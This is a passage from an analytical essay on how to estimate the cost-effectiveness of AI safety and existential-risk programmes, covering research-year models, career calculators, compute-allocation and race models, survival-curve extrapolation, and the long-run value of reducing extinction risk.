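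The running example behaves the same way on a smaller scale. With a post-peril hazard of 0.01%, its chance of permanent loss within 1,000 years is 17%. Raising the hazard to 0.1% increases that chance to 65%. Forecasts to 2100 would barely help in choosing between the two values, because few of the losses in the secure state would have happened by then.

More forecasts of the same kind would probably not narrow Sepulveda-Jimenez's range. The forecasters were asked about "extinction", but the models describe a collapse. The analysis includes a parameter for how closely the two correspond, and the data barely moved it from its prior. Forecasts of extinction by 2100 cannot show how the forecasters would judge a lasting collapse, or what they expect in the 900 years that follow. Researchers could survey forecasters directly about both, and about the hazard given that humanity already has AI it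 can control.

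## Estimating how much an intervention changes a transition

The running example assumed that programme A, which costs $1 billion, cuts d, the yearly chance of loss in the perilous state, by 1%, and that programme B, which costs the same, raises s, the yearly chance of becoming secure, by 1.5%. An evaluator needs fairly accurate estimates of both effects to choose between the programmes, because at either of the example's post-peril hazards, the less cost-effective programme would match the other if its effect were about 1.4 times as large. However, nobody can measure either effect directly.

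### From dollars to risk

The usual approach is to break the effect into links that are easier to judge. Money pays for staff and compute, the staff produce research or policy proposals, developers or governments adopt some of them, and adoption changes a transition probability. An illustrative chain for programme A might look like this:

| Link | Illustrative assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and compute | $400,000 per research-year | 2,500 research-years |
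| Additional work | Half would not have happened otherwise | 1,250 research-years |
| Research | One usable testing method per 50 research-years | 25 methods |
| Adoption | Leading developers adopt one in five | 5 methods in use |
| Risk | Each method in use cuts d by 0.2% | d falls by about 1% |

Suppose each of the five assumptions is too favourable by a factor of 1.5, a moderate error for any of them. The errors multiply to 7.6, so the true cut in d is 0.13% instead of 1%. With a post-peril hazard of 0.01%, A's cost per expected year of civilisation rises from $120 million to more than $900 million. If each assumption is too favourable by a factor of two, the combined error is a factor of 32.

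Errors in different directions partly cancel. If the errors in the five numbers are independent and lognormal, and each number has a 90% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, their product has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about 4.7. The cut in d would then probably lie between 0.2% and 4.7%. But the errors are unlikely to be independent when one enthusiastic applicant supplies all five numbers.

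There is also less evidence for the later links in the chain. A funder can check salaries against accounts and count publications, but adoption is harder to assess. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence of how well these work over the long term. A developer that delays a release for more testing also risks losing customers to a less cautious rival. There is no direct evidence for the last link, from a method in use to a lower chance of catastrophe.

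### Counting research-years

One response is to end the estimate before the links in the causal chain that nobody can measure. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published models of seven programmes meant to draw students and professionals into safety research. It measured their benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is a year of work done today by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness. Adversarial robustness is the study of how to make AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

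For each participant, the models multiplied several weights together and added up the product over 60 years:

QARYs = ∫ labour × role × ability × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI dt

A professor's time counted ten times as much as a scientist's, and an engineer's or doctoral student's time counted a tenth as much as a scientist's. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviours planted in an AI system, counted as ten times as relevant as research on adversarial robustness. Research lost 20% of its value for each year of delay, on the argument that early work in a small field attracts more researchers. The benefit of a programme was the total research value with it minus the total without it.

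The simplest worked example spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a scientist and would otherwise do no relevant research. Working from year 2 to year 60 gives each student 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs before any discounting, so the programme produces 11.6, or 58 per million dollars. The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
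|---|---|---|---|
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan detection prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Baseline: one scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Baseline: one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
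| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Atlas Fellowship for school students | $9 million | 43 | 4.7 |

The adjustments for delay, productivity and people leaving the field cut the professional programmes' results by a factor of about 14, but the Atlas Fellowship's by about 70, because its participants would start research much later. The 20% discount excludes the reasonable opposing view that safety research becomes more useful once researchers can study more advanced systems. If research instead gained 20% in value each year, a research-year eight years from now would get about 26 times the weight the models gave it. Relevance was even more open to dispute, and the modellers acknowledged that two plausible views of it could produce results that differ by a factor of a thousand.

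Readers of the models questioned the baselines in particular. They asked how one scientist could produce 84 research-years in a year. The scientist was supposed to be ten times as able as the average researcher and to work on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100 before adjustments for time and productivity. One reader looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found only ability settings of one. Another asked how a conference social could be worth about half a research-year per guest. The model assumed that attending made guests' later research about 25% more relevant on average, an effect that nobody had measured.

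Converting the unit into risk makes this result look even less plausible. Suppose that funding the baseline scientist reduces existential risk at Sempere's mean rate for safety research, 0.136 basis points per million dollars. Each QARY would then reduce the risk by 0.0008 basis points, and the $5,200 social would reduce it by 0.12. That is equivalent to preventing about 96,000 expected deaths among people now alive. Hardly anyone would accept that figure, but the problem is much harder to see when the result is given as 150 research-years.

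The Center for AI Safety chose research-years as its unit because programme staff can gather some evidence about careers and topics, and because estimating risk would have required strong further assumptions. The unit is reasonable for comparing similar research programmes, but work by politicians, lobbyists or military leaders has no value in it, so it cannot be used to compare a research fellowship with a treaty. It also leaves out whether developers use the results, so two research-years of equal quality may differ greatly in their effect on risk.

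Public work since then has mostly measured outputs even further from risk. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Austin (2025) multiplied the minutes viewers spent watching by weights for the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and how far the evaluator agreed with that message. Good channels produced about 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar, compared with about 8 unadjusted minutes from paying YouTube to promote a video. The channel figures are averages over past spending, as Abramovitch and Austin acknowledge, but a donor needs to know what the next dollar would buy.

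Even the factual inputs were disputed. Michaël Trazzi, who ran one of the channels, replied that the estimate undercounted his short videos' viewing time by a factor of ten and overstated the cost threefold. His corrections raised the channel's score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch defended the higher cost because it included unpaid time. Disagreement over views and costs, which leave records, changed the score by a factor of about 20, so disagreements about adoption and risk are likely to be much larger.

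### One more safety researcher

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, carried the calculation all the way from a career to lives saved. Hazem, a first-year university student, wanted to compare becoming a safety researcher with earning money to donate. The calculator's main default inputs were:

| Input | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of AI catastrophe | 0.75% | Attributed to Samotsvety, a forecasting group |
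| Cut in that risk per doubling of research | 5% | A forum comment suggesting 5–10% |
| The newcomer's research | 1.7 research-years out of about 15,000 | 3.6 working years before advanced AI, at a junior's productivity |
| Share that nobody else would have done | 30% | Judgement |
| People at stake | 90 billion | Present and future people, allowing for other extinction risks |
| Cost of saving a life by donating | $4,000 | The range given by GiveWell, a charity evaluator |

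The resulting benefit was equal to that of donating $13.6 million to GiveWell's charities. Hazem then allowed for the chance that advanced AI would make those donations less useful, either by ending poverty anyway or by killing the people they had saved. After that adjustment, a donor who wanted to do as much good as the researcher would have to give an average of $5.1 million a year until advanced AI arrived.

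The stated inputs give half the published figure. An extra 1.7 research-years adds 0.011% to the field's work. At 5% per doubling, this lowers the risk by 0.00084% of its value, or about 6 in 100 million in absolute terms. Multiplying by 30% and by 90 billion people gives about 1,700 lives, worth $6.8 million at $4,000 each. That still far exceeds a typical researcher's salary, but excluding future generations and counting only the 8 billion people now alive would divide it by 11.

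Hazem reports that lowering the assumed chance of catastrophe to 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction caused by AI, halves the required donation to about $2.5 million a year. Hazem also gives a figure of $1 million if the assumed effect of each doubling is lowered from 5% to 3%, although a proportional fall would leave about $3 million. Nobody has measured the effect of a doubling.

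In May 2026 a member of Samotsvety pointed out that the group's published estimate of AI catastrophe was 25%, not 0.75%, and that the forecast cited for the career length did not exist in that form. Hazem could not trace the 0.75% figure and thought it had probably gone unchecked during an AI-assisted search for sources. Hazem left the article unchanged but now endorses it only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply, and warns that other inputs may be wrong too.

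Raising the risk input from 0.75% to 25% would multiply the benefit by about 33, so the Samotsvety member thought the original still served as a conservative estimate. The risk input is conservative, but that doesn't make the whole calculation conservative. The 5% per doubling could be far too high, and the calculator didn't allow for research that does harm.

### Deriving the effect from a mechanism

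Hazem's calculator takes the effect of research as an input. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, instead computes the effect by modelling how safety work changes the danger. The model follows a single AI developer during an 18-month "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts. The developer initially devotes 50% of its compute to making AI more capable, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. In this model, catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control over AI.

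The hazard in any month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−K)

F is the level of capability, which rises from 0 to 1. The first term, h(F), is the danger of operating AI at that level for a month, and k(F) is the danger of each further step in capability. K is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress means more months of exposure to the first danger, but it also gives safety researchers more time before the next step. Knowledge grows each month by

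0.086 × [½ + ½√(m/5%)]

where m is the share of compute that goes to safety. Half of the learning at the original share needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

With the original shares, that probability is 75%. Gan then supposes that a regulator allows compute to be moved from customers to safety research, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have received during the period. Under this limit, a constant safety share can reach 14.8%, which lowers the probability to 58%. Devoting more than a third of compute to safety at first, then returning to 5% halfway up the capability scale, lowers it to 51%. Early safety research works better because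 the knowledge it produces protects against all later risks, and because customers lose less while compute is scarce and models are weaker.

If the initial probability is 25%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Both results come from the same 49% cut in H, so the second is not separate evidence that the plan works. The model allows a larger reduction, from 75% to 14.5%, if customers give up 69% of their services, the developer also slows capability research, and customers cannot use the compute that becomes free at the end of the period.

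The size of these effects depends mostly on one assumption. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, which also judges that a stricter safety regime would reduce it to 40%. Gan treats that regime as a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. The resulting productivity of 0.086 a month implies that one year of safety work at the original 5% share removes 64% of all later hazard. At Hazem's 5% per doubling, removing that much would take about 20 doublings, a millionfold increase in research. The two estimates are not quite comparable, since Gan's researchers work with much more advanced AI, but the gap between them is far larger than any other disagreement about programme A's chain.

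Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. If the danger continues, a constant plan with the same 11.5% budget leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. The model represents rivals only by a rule that no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late. Gan describes the figures as the consequences of the judgements made in one scenario, not as estimates of the real probability.

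The model is more informative about where to get the compute for safety. At the original shares, a developer loses less by taking compute from customers than from capability research if customers can immediately use all the compute that is freed when the period ends. Once capability research takes more than about 64% of compute, the developer loses less by slowing that research, however much compute customers can use. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though that includes free users and internal use. Gan concludes from these figures that the extra safety compute should come from capability research.

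To use a result like this in the three-state model, an evaluator has to include the chance that a developer adopts the plan. Applying Gan's 49% cut to the running example would lower the chance that advanced AI's arrival is fatal from one in eleven (9.1%) to about 4.8%, and would add about 430 expected years if the post-peril hazard is 0.01%. A $1 billion programme could not pay for so large a shift of compute across the industry, but it might pay for research and advocacy that made the shift more likely. If it raised the chance of adoption by two percentage points, it would add about 8.6 expected years, close to programme A's 8.3.

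*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, each firm spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

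In the model, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical number. Above it, achieving AGI has negative expected value, but firms race anyway because a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, as Dziuda explains in an article by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026). Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes AGI safer only below the critical number. The same grant of compute to developers could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with few firms and increase it in one with many.

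Suppose another entrant raises the yearly chance of AI's arrival from 2.2% to 2.4%, and the chance that arrival is fatal from one in eleven to one in ten. The yearly chance of loss rises by a fifth, but the chance of security rises by only 8%. At a post-peril hazard of 0.01%, this reduces the expected future by about 95 years, eleven times what programme A adds. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public project can sometimes help, because rivals slow down when a competitor does.

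Competition has different effects in other models. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), companies that build products on a developer's model bear some of the costs of unsafe AI and will pay more for a safer model, and competition among them generally leads the developer to invest more in safety. These results are compatible because the first concerns competition between developers and the second concerns competition between their customers. But customers notice product failures, which a developer could reduce without doing much about loss of control.

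### What others would have done anyway

Programme A's chain assumes that half of the work would not have happened without the grant, and Hazem's calculator uses 30%. Such percentages are usually guesses. Hazem points out that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold, and treats this as a sign that a newcomer is not fully replaceable. It could equally suggest the reverse, because if many qualified people apply for each place, somebody else would probably have filled it.

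A training programme could estimate its effect by comparing the later careers of applicants it narrowly accepted with those of applicants it narrowly rejected. This comparison could miss much of the benefit, which may come mainly from a few outstanding participants who were never near the cut-off, but it would still be better evidence than asking graduates whether the course had helped them. An evaluation specialist who audited 17 AI safety training programmes found that none had published any comparison group.

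Funders face the same problem when they assess their own impact. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, credits organisations such as Coefficient Giving with a strong record of starting projects and careers that would not otherwise have existed. That may well be right, but it is hard to verify because a grantmaker rarely learns what a rejected founder did next or which other funder would have supported the projects it funded.

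Often the work would have happened anyway, but later. Suppose programme A's testing methods would have appeared two years later without the programme. The grant then deserves credit for only two years of lower risk, which is worth 0.36 expected years instead of 8.3. A single percentage for "would not have happened otherwise" does not distinguish between creating work and speeding it up.

### Diminishing returns

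The next dollar usually does less than the average dollar before it, because the best projects and people get funded first. A simple model is that each doubling of research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk, say 5%. An extra research-year then removes ten times as much risk in a field that has done 1,500 research-years as in one that has done 15,000, if the remaining risk is the same. Over three doublings, the average research-year removes about 2.6 times as much risk as the last one. A calculator that credits a newcomer with an average share of the field's achievements will therefore overstate the newcomer's effect. This kind of mistake could explain the twofold gap in Hazem's total.

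We can use the same rule to check the estimate for programme A. Adding its 1,250 research-years to Hazem's 15,000 is about an eighth of a doubling, which would cut the risk by 0.6% at 5% per doubling and by 1.2% at 10%. The chain gave 1%, which is within that range. All of these figures rest on guesses, so their agreement isn't evidence that any of them is right, but a result of 10% from the chain would have needed an explanation.

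Returns do not always diminish smoothly. The Center for AI Safety's modellers noted that a social event scales much less well than a workshop or a prize, so a funder could not spend a large budget effectively on socials alone. A treaty campaign may have almost no effect until it persuades enough governments, and then a large one. For a programme like that, the evaluator should estimate how much the grant raises the chance of crossing the threshold.

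### Backfire

A programme can also make catastrophe more likely. In a comment on Hazem's post, Michael Dickens argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. He also suspected that work on today's models draws researchers away from problems that matter more for superintelligent AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, replied that the hard part is having any positive effect, since useless work takes up attention and exaggerated claims of progress create false hope.

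Hazem's proposed fix was to assume, for example, a 90% chance that each doubling lowers risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises risk by 10%. That would reduce the expected benefit by only a fifth. Dickens answered that a researcher should first be able to explain why earlier work did harm and how to avoid repeating it. His advice is sensible because the chance of harm depends on the project. A method that makes AI systems follow instructions more reliably also makes them more useful to customers, while a test for hidden behaviours may add much less to their usefulness. Rethink Priorities is more pessimistic about small projects, and its default settings treat no effect as their most likely result.

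The three-state model helps show when faster progress is harmful. Suppose programme A still cuts d by 1% but also speeds up AI development. If the speed-up raises both d and s by 1%, A keeps 7.9 of its 8.3 expected years at a post-peril hazard of 0.01%, because AI arrives sooner but is no more likely to be fatal. If it raises only d by 1%, nearly all the benefit disappears. Evaluators therefore need to ask whether faster progress leaves less time to develop safeguards, as it does in Gan's model.

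Gan also considers the possibility that safety compute advances capability, in which case moving compute into safety delays progress less and a regulator who knew this could move more. Among the 13 versions of the technology that Gan tested, not knowing about this overlap raised catastrophe risk by up to 5.9 percentage points at the 11.5% budget, in the case where customers could use all the freed compute. Finding out whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced that worst-case increase.

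### Why estimates go stale, and why people still make them

Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone published estimates of how much a $10 million donation to a given safety organisation would reduce extinction risk. Claire Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before moving to AI safety grantmaking, gave several reasons why such estimates are less useful than those for global health. Research topics can go in and out of fashion within a few years. An organisation that works with one political party may lose most of its expected value after an election. GiveWell can rely on trials that took years to run, including one she recalled taking eight years, whereas an estimate of a safety programme may be out of date before anyone uses it.

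Dickens agreed that nobody could match GiveWell's rigour, since readers would dispute the inputs and small changes to them would greatly change the results. He still thought such estimates were underrated and wanted more people to put numbers on their beliefs. Trazzi had argued that even rough estimates would help donors. The conference social example supports their view, because converting its research-years into deaths prevented reveals an implausible assumption that a general description of the event would have hidden.

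Rough numbers are most useful when the options differ by more than the likely error. Hazem suggested acting on a comparison between careers only if one came out at least five times better than the other. By that standard, the 1.4-fold gap between programmes A and B gives almost no reason to fund one over the other. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, proposed stating a set of assumptions and then estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under them. Laura Duffy's evaluation applies this approach to twelve scenarios.

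Evaluators can also reduce the work of keeping estimates current by dating each link separately. A new generation of AI systems might change programme A's adoption rate and the effect of each testing method within months, while the cost of a research-year would probably change more slowly.

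## Extending the benefit beyond the evidence

Suppose an evaluator knew exactly how much programme A would lower the yearly chance of loss over the next five years. The programme's value would still depend on how long the effect lasted, what hazard a rescued civilisation would face later, and how much each of its later years was worth. Health economists must answer similar questions when they extrapolate past the end of a trial.

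### Survival curves after a trial

A drug's average survival benefit is the area between the survival curves of treated and untreated patients, measured until everyone has died. To estimate it from a short trial, analysts fit curves to the data and extend them. *Survival Analysis for Economic Evaluations Alongside Clinical Trials* (Latimer, 2011) gives an example of a trial that ended after about 40 weeks. By then the disease had not progressed in about 45% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients, so the rest of both curves had to come from a model.

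The choice of curve can greatly change the answer. *Extrapolation beyond the end of trials to estimate long term survival* (Latimer and Adler, 2022) fitted six standard curves to the same simulated trial.

| Curve | Mean survival, treated (days) | Mean survival, untreated (days) | Benefit (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 484 | 302 | 182 |
| Log-normal | 516 | 354 | 162 |
| Log-logistic | 478 | 341 | 137 |
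| Generalised gamma | 329 | 238 | 91 |
| Weibull | 321 | 233 | 88 |
| Gompertz | 276 | 215 | 61 |

All six curves seem to fit the trial data well, yet the largest estimated benefit is three times the smallest. The curves differ in how the hazard can change over time. It stays constant in an exponential curve, can rise or fall steadily in a Gompertz curve, and rises and then falls in a log-normal curve.

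Latimer and Adler also describe two NICE appraisals. For pembrolizumab, a drug for advanced cancer of the oesophagus, the committee accepted four ways of extending the curves as credible. The benefit ranged from 0.50 to 1.07 QALYs per person, and the cost per QALY was twice as high in the least optimistic analysis as in the most optimistic. For tisagenlecleucel, a cell therapy for leukaemia, the committee considered mixture cure models, which predict survival separately for cured and uncured patients. The estimated share of cured patients varied by 35 percentage points between models, enough to change the therapy's value from potentially acceptable to unacceptable. The committee preferred a lower share than the manufacturer's, because the manufacturer's model predicted more cured patients than there were patients in the trials still free of relapse or other events.

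The secure state in the three-state model plays the same role as a cure. Most of the long-run benefit comes from those who have escaped the original danger, and Latimer and Adler warn that it may be impossible to estimate their share reliably from short-term data. The committee could at least check the manufacturer's figure against patients in a trial, whereas an AI safety evaluator has nothing similar to check against.

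Latimer advises analysts to fit several curves and test how well each matches the data, but considers it even more important to justify the extrapolation, which they can do with longer studies, knowledge of the disease and expert opinion. *Flexible Methods for Survival Analysis* (Rutherford, Lambert and colleagues, 2020) describes more elaborate curves for hazards with complex shapes. These can fit the trial data more closely without forecasting any better. One common type cannot produce a new turning point after the data end unless the analyst adds outside information. In a case study in Kearns's doctoral thesis, every method considered could extrapolate poorly if the future was unlike the observed period. The first years of advanced AI may well be unlike the later ones, so a model's ability to reproduce recent incidents or forecasts is little reason to trust its predictions about the next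 thousand years.

### How long the effect lasts

Extending a survival curve does not show whether the treatment keeps working. Pennington's one-page guide to curve selection, *Survival Analysis*, lists the plausibility of the long-term treatment effect as a separate check. Jennings, Rutherford and Lambert (2025) model an effect that fades smoothly until treated patients face the same hazard as everyone else.

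The running example assumed that both programmes would work for as long as the peril lasted. If they stop earlier, they lose much of their value. In the first year, programme A prevents a loss with probability 0.00002, and each loss it prevents saves an expected 9,136 years, for a gain of 0.18 years. Later years add slightly less, because civilisation may already have left the perilous state. With the same illustrative inputs and a post-peril hazard of 0.01%, the gains are:

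| How long the effect lasts | Years gained, A | Years gained, B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 20 years | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 50 years | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| The whole peril | 8.3 | 11.6 |

B is still worth more than A if both effects last equally long, but A is worth twice as much as B if its testing methods remain in use throughout the peril and B's effect ends after 20 years. If A's effect instead shrank by a tenth each year, the programme would gain only 1.5 years.

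Muñoz Morán contrasts a law restricting computing power for AI, which a new government might repeal after five years, with a shield in space that could protect Earth from asteroids for thousands of years. The report suggests that benefits are unlikely to last more than 50 years, because political and technological changes weaken most effects and somebody else would probably have taken a similar action eventually. This is a hypothesis, and the report has no data on past programmes to test it.

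A reliable method of controlling AI could be an exception, but the evaluator has to be careful about where to enter it in the model. Programme B's effect on the yearly chance of becoming secure might end after 20 years, but a civilisation that became secure during those years would stay secure, so the model already includes a permanent benefit. An evaluator who also made B's effect on the yearly chance permanent would be assuming that the programme would go on helping every civilisation still in peril.

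### Muñoz Morán's twenty combinations

Muñoz Morán's general formula lets the evaluator vary the hazard and the value of each year separately:

E(w) = Σ [(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) … (1 − r_t)] × v_t, summed over t = 1, 2, …, T

Here r_t is the chance of extinction in year t, v_t is the value of that year if humanity survives it, and T is the last year in which humanity could physically survive in the universe. A programme that cuts the risk by a fraction f for P years replaces r_t with (1 − f)r_t in those years. The programme's value is the new total minus the old one.

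In the earlier example, halving a 0.22% yearly risk for five years gave a gain of about 28.6 present years, assuming that the world ends after 10,000 years. (The text describes that risk as a one-in-five chance of surviving the century, but it is a one-in-five chance of not surviving.) Removing the 10,000-year limit raises the gain to about 45 years, because at the later hazard of 0.01% a year, a civilisation that gets through the first century has a 37% chance of reaching the limit. This contradicts Muñoz Morán's suggestion that the limit hardly matters because the sum has converged by then.

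The report then combines four paths for the risk with five for the value of a year. The risk can stay constant, fall after one perilous period, fall and then rise again in a second perilous period, or decline exponentially towards a floor. The value of a year can stay constant, grow linearly, grow with the square or cube of time, or follow a logistic curve, which rises steeply and then levels off at a cap. In the cubic case, a year 1,000 years from now is worth 1,331 times as much as this year. Economists and philosophers have used cubic growth to represent a civilisation spreading through space, because the volume it occupies grows with the cube of the distance travelled.

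For a programme that cuts the risk by one part in 10,000 for five years, the gains in present years are:

| Risk path | Constant value | Linear | Quadratic | Cubic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.0005 | 0.0027 | 0.025 | 0.34 | 180 |
| One perilous period | 0.0089 | 0.91 | 182 | 54,600 | 8,620 |
| Two perilous periods | 0.0073 | 0.74 | 147 | 44,100 | 6,990 |
| Exponential decline | 0.0005 | 0.0031 | 0.033 | 0.56 | 203 |

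The same programme is worth about four hours of present civilisation in one corner of the table and more than 50,000 years in another, a difference of about eight orders of magnitude, even though its effect on the risk is the same. With one perilous period, moving from constant to cubic value multiplies the gain by 11 million according to the report's text, but by about 6.2 million according to its table. With either figure, the assumed growth path can outweigh everything an evaluator learns about the programme.

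How long the effect lasts matters less than this, and extending it has diminishing returns. With one perilous period and constant value, extending the effect from 5 to 50 years multiplies the gain by ten, but extending it from 50 to 500 years multiplies the gain by only 2.3, because most of the danger has passed by then.

Growth in the value of future years has little effect on the choice between A and B, but it matters when a funder compares either one with bed nets. Both programmes work by making survival more likely, so faster growth raises the value of both. Suppose that each year in the running example is worth more than the one before by 1% of a present year. With a post-peril hazard of 0.01%, A's gain rises from 8.3 to about 840 present years and B's from 11.6 to about 1,180, so B remains about 1.4 times as valuable as A. With a hazard of 0.1%, both gains rise more than tenfold and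 A stays ahead.

### When the total is finite

The formula's sum may run over infinitely many years. To find out whether it stays finite, Muñoz Morán compares each term with the one before. The ratio is

(v_{t+1}/v_t) × (1 − r_{t+1})

If the ratio of each term to the one before settles below 1, the total is finite. Under linear, quadratic or cubic growth, v_{t+1}/v_t approaches 1 because each year's increase becomes a smaller share of the existing value. It also approaches 1 under logistic growth, which levels off. In all these cases, any hazard that settles at a positive level, however small, makes the total finite.

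Two changes can break this result, the first of which is exponential growth without a cap. At a hazard of 0.01% a year, the total would be infinite if value grew by more than about 0.01% a year forever. Limits on the matter and energy within human reach make such growth implausible, which is a good reason to prefer the logistic curve.

The total can also be infinite if the hazard falls to zero. If it falls exponentially, humanity has some chance of surviving forever, so the total is infinite even if the value of each year is constant. If it falls more slowly, the total can be finite or infinite. For example, if the hazard in year t is 2/(t + 2), the chance of surviving t years is 2/[(t + 1)(t + 2)]. The expected number of years is then finite, but the expected value is infinite if the value of each year grows linearly. Averaging over possible hazards can also produce an infinite total even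 if the total is finite for every hazard, as it did with the uniform prior over the risk per century.

An infinite total cannot be used to rank programmes, since both may have one. The evaluator can still compare their totals up to the same distant date. If the post-peril hazard were zero, A would raise the chance of permanent security by 8.3 basis points and B by 12.2, so B would have the larger total at every sufficiently late date.

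A finite total can also be misleading. One reader objected that the model's hazard of one in 10,000 a year after the peril gives humanity only about one chance in 10⁴³ of surviving another million years. The model would give the same odds to a civilisation that had already lasted two million years, although most people would expect it to have a fair chance of reaching three million. In the reader's view, the totals were finite because the model had nearly ruled out a long future from the start. The model's author replied that the default numbers had little data behind them and that users should try others, including a much lower hazard. The author agreed that the risk was unlikely to stay constant over long eras, but thought it could rise as well as fall, and noted that a yearly hazard of 0.01% still means a 99% chance of surviving each century.

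The objection is sound as a criticism of using one fixed hazard, because a small probability of a very low hazard can dominate the result, as in the earlier average of two models. If the post-peril hazard has a 1% chance of being one in a million a year and a 99% chance of being one in 10,000, A's expected gain rises from 8.3 to about 16.5 years.

### Outside events that erase an effect

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether the importance of the far future grows faster than people's ability to influence it shrinks. The paper analyses attempts to put the world into a better state that will last. Such an attempt achieves little unless both the better state and its alternative would persist. For example, saving humanity from a danger this century does little good if humanity dies out soon afterwards, or if another intelligent species would soon have replaced it.

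Tarsney calls the events that end an effect "exogenous nullifying events". Negative ones destroy the good state, as a later catastrophe would. Positive ones bring it about anyway, as when a new civilisation evolves on Earth or arrives from elsewhere. If such events occur at a rate r per year, the chance that none has happened by year t is e^(−rt), so r works like a discount rate.

The comparison is between two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would produce 10,000 QALYs, based on GiveWell's estimate that vitamin A supplements save a life for about $3,000. Work on existential risk would raise the chance that civilisation still exists in 1,000 years by p. Its value after that date is

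p × ∫ [v_e + v_s × n(t)] e^(−rt) dt

where v_e is the yearly value of civilisation on Earth, v_s is the yearly value of each settled star system, and n(t) is the number of stars settled by year t. Settlers spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, so n(t) grows roughly with the cube of time. Tarsney assumes 6 billion QALYs a year on Earth and 300 million per star.

Tarsney sets p by supposing that all of humanity's labour over the next 1,000 years could raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. A million dollars buys two trillionths of that labour, which gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁴. This deliberately pessimistic estimate implies a price of $5,000 trillion per basis point, about 4,000 times the cost in Jones's baseline.

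Divided by the value of the public health programme, the results are:

| Yearly rate of nullifying events | With space settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 450 billion | 1.2 |

With space settlement, work on existential risk is the better option if the rate is below 0.000135 a year, or about one in 7,400. If humanity stays on Earth, the rate must be below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in 83 million. The running example's two post-peril hazards, 0.01% and 0.1%, fall on either side of the settlement threshold. In the settlement model, a tenfold fall in the rate can raise the value about ten-thousandfold, because civilisation has more time to spread and the number of settled stars grows with the cube of that time.

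The Earth-only threshold looks almost impossible to meet mostly because the value of p is pessimistic. If $1 million bought as much risk reduction as it does in Jones's baseline, and the gain lasted through the first 1,000 years, the threshold would rise to about one in 20,000 a year. In Tarsney's more optimistic case, p is one in ten billion and life in the solar system becomes 100 times as valuable. The threshold is then 0.6% a year, which even a civilisation confined to one planet might meet.

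Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. Suppose space settlement has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening and, if it does, the rate has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being as low as one in a million. Work on existential risk still comes out 47 times better than public health. Adding small chances of faster travel and of stars that each support 10²⁵ happy lives raises the advantage to about 160 billion. This larger figure depends on assumptions whose joint probability Tarsney puts at about one in 10¹⁴, which must then be multiplied by the tiny chance that the money makes any difference. Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future holds if people are willing to maximise expected value, but may depend on minuscule probabilities of enormous benefits.

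Thorstad has two objections to the settlement model. First, the threshold equals a risk of about 1.3% a century, well below what many people who worry about existential risk think humanity faces now. This objection matters only if the risk stays that high, since the rate in the model applies from 1,000 years onwards. Second, settlers would probably fill a new world before moving on. If each world took 1,000 years to settle, the threshold would fall to about 0.145% a century.

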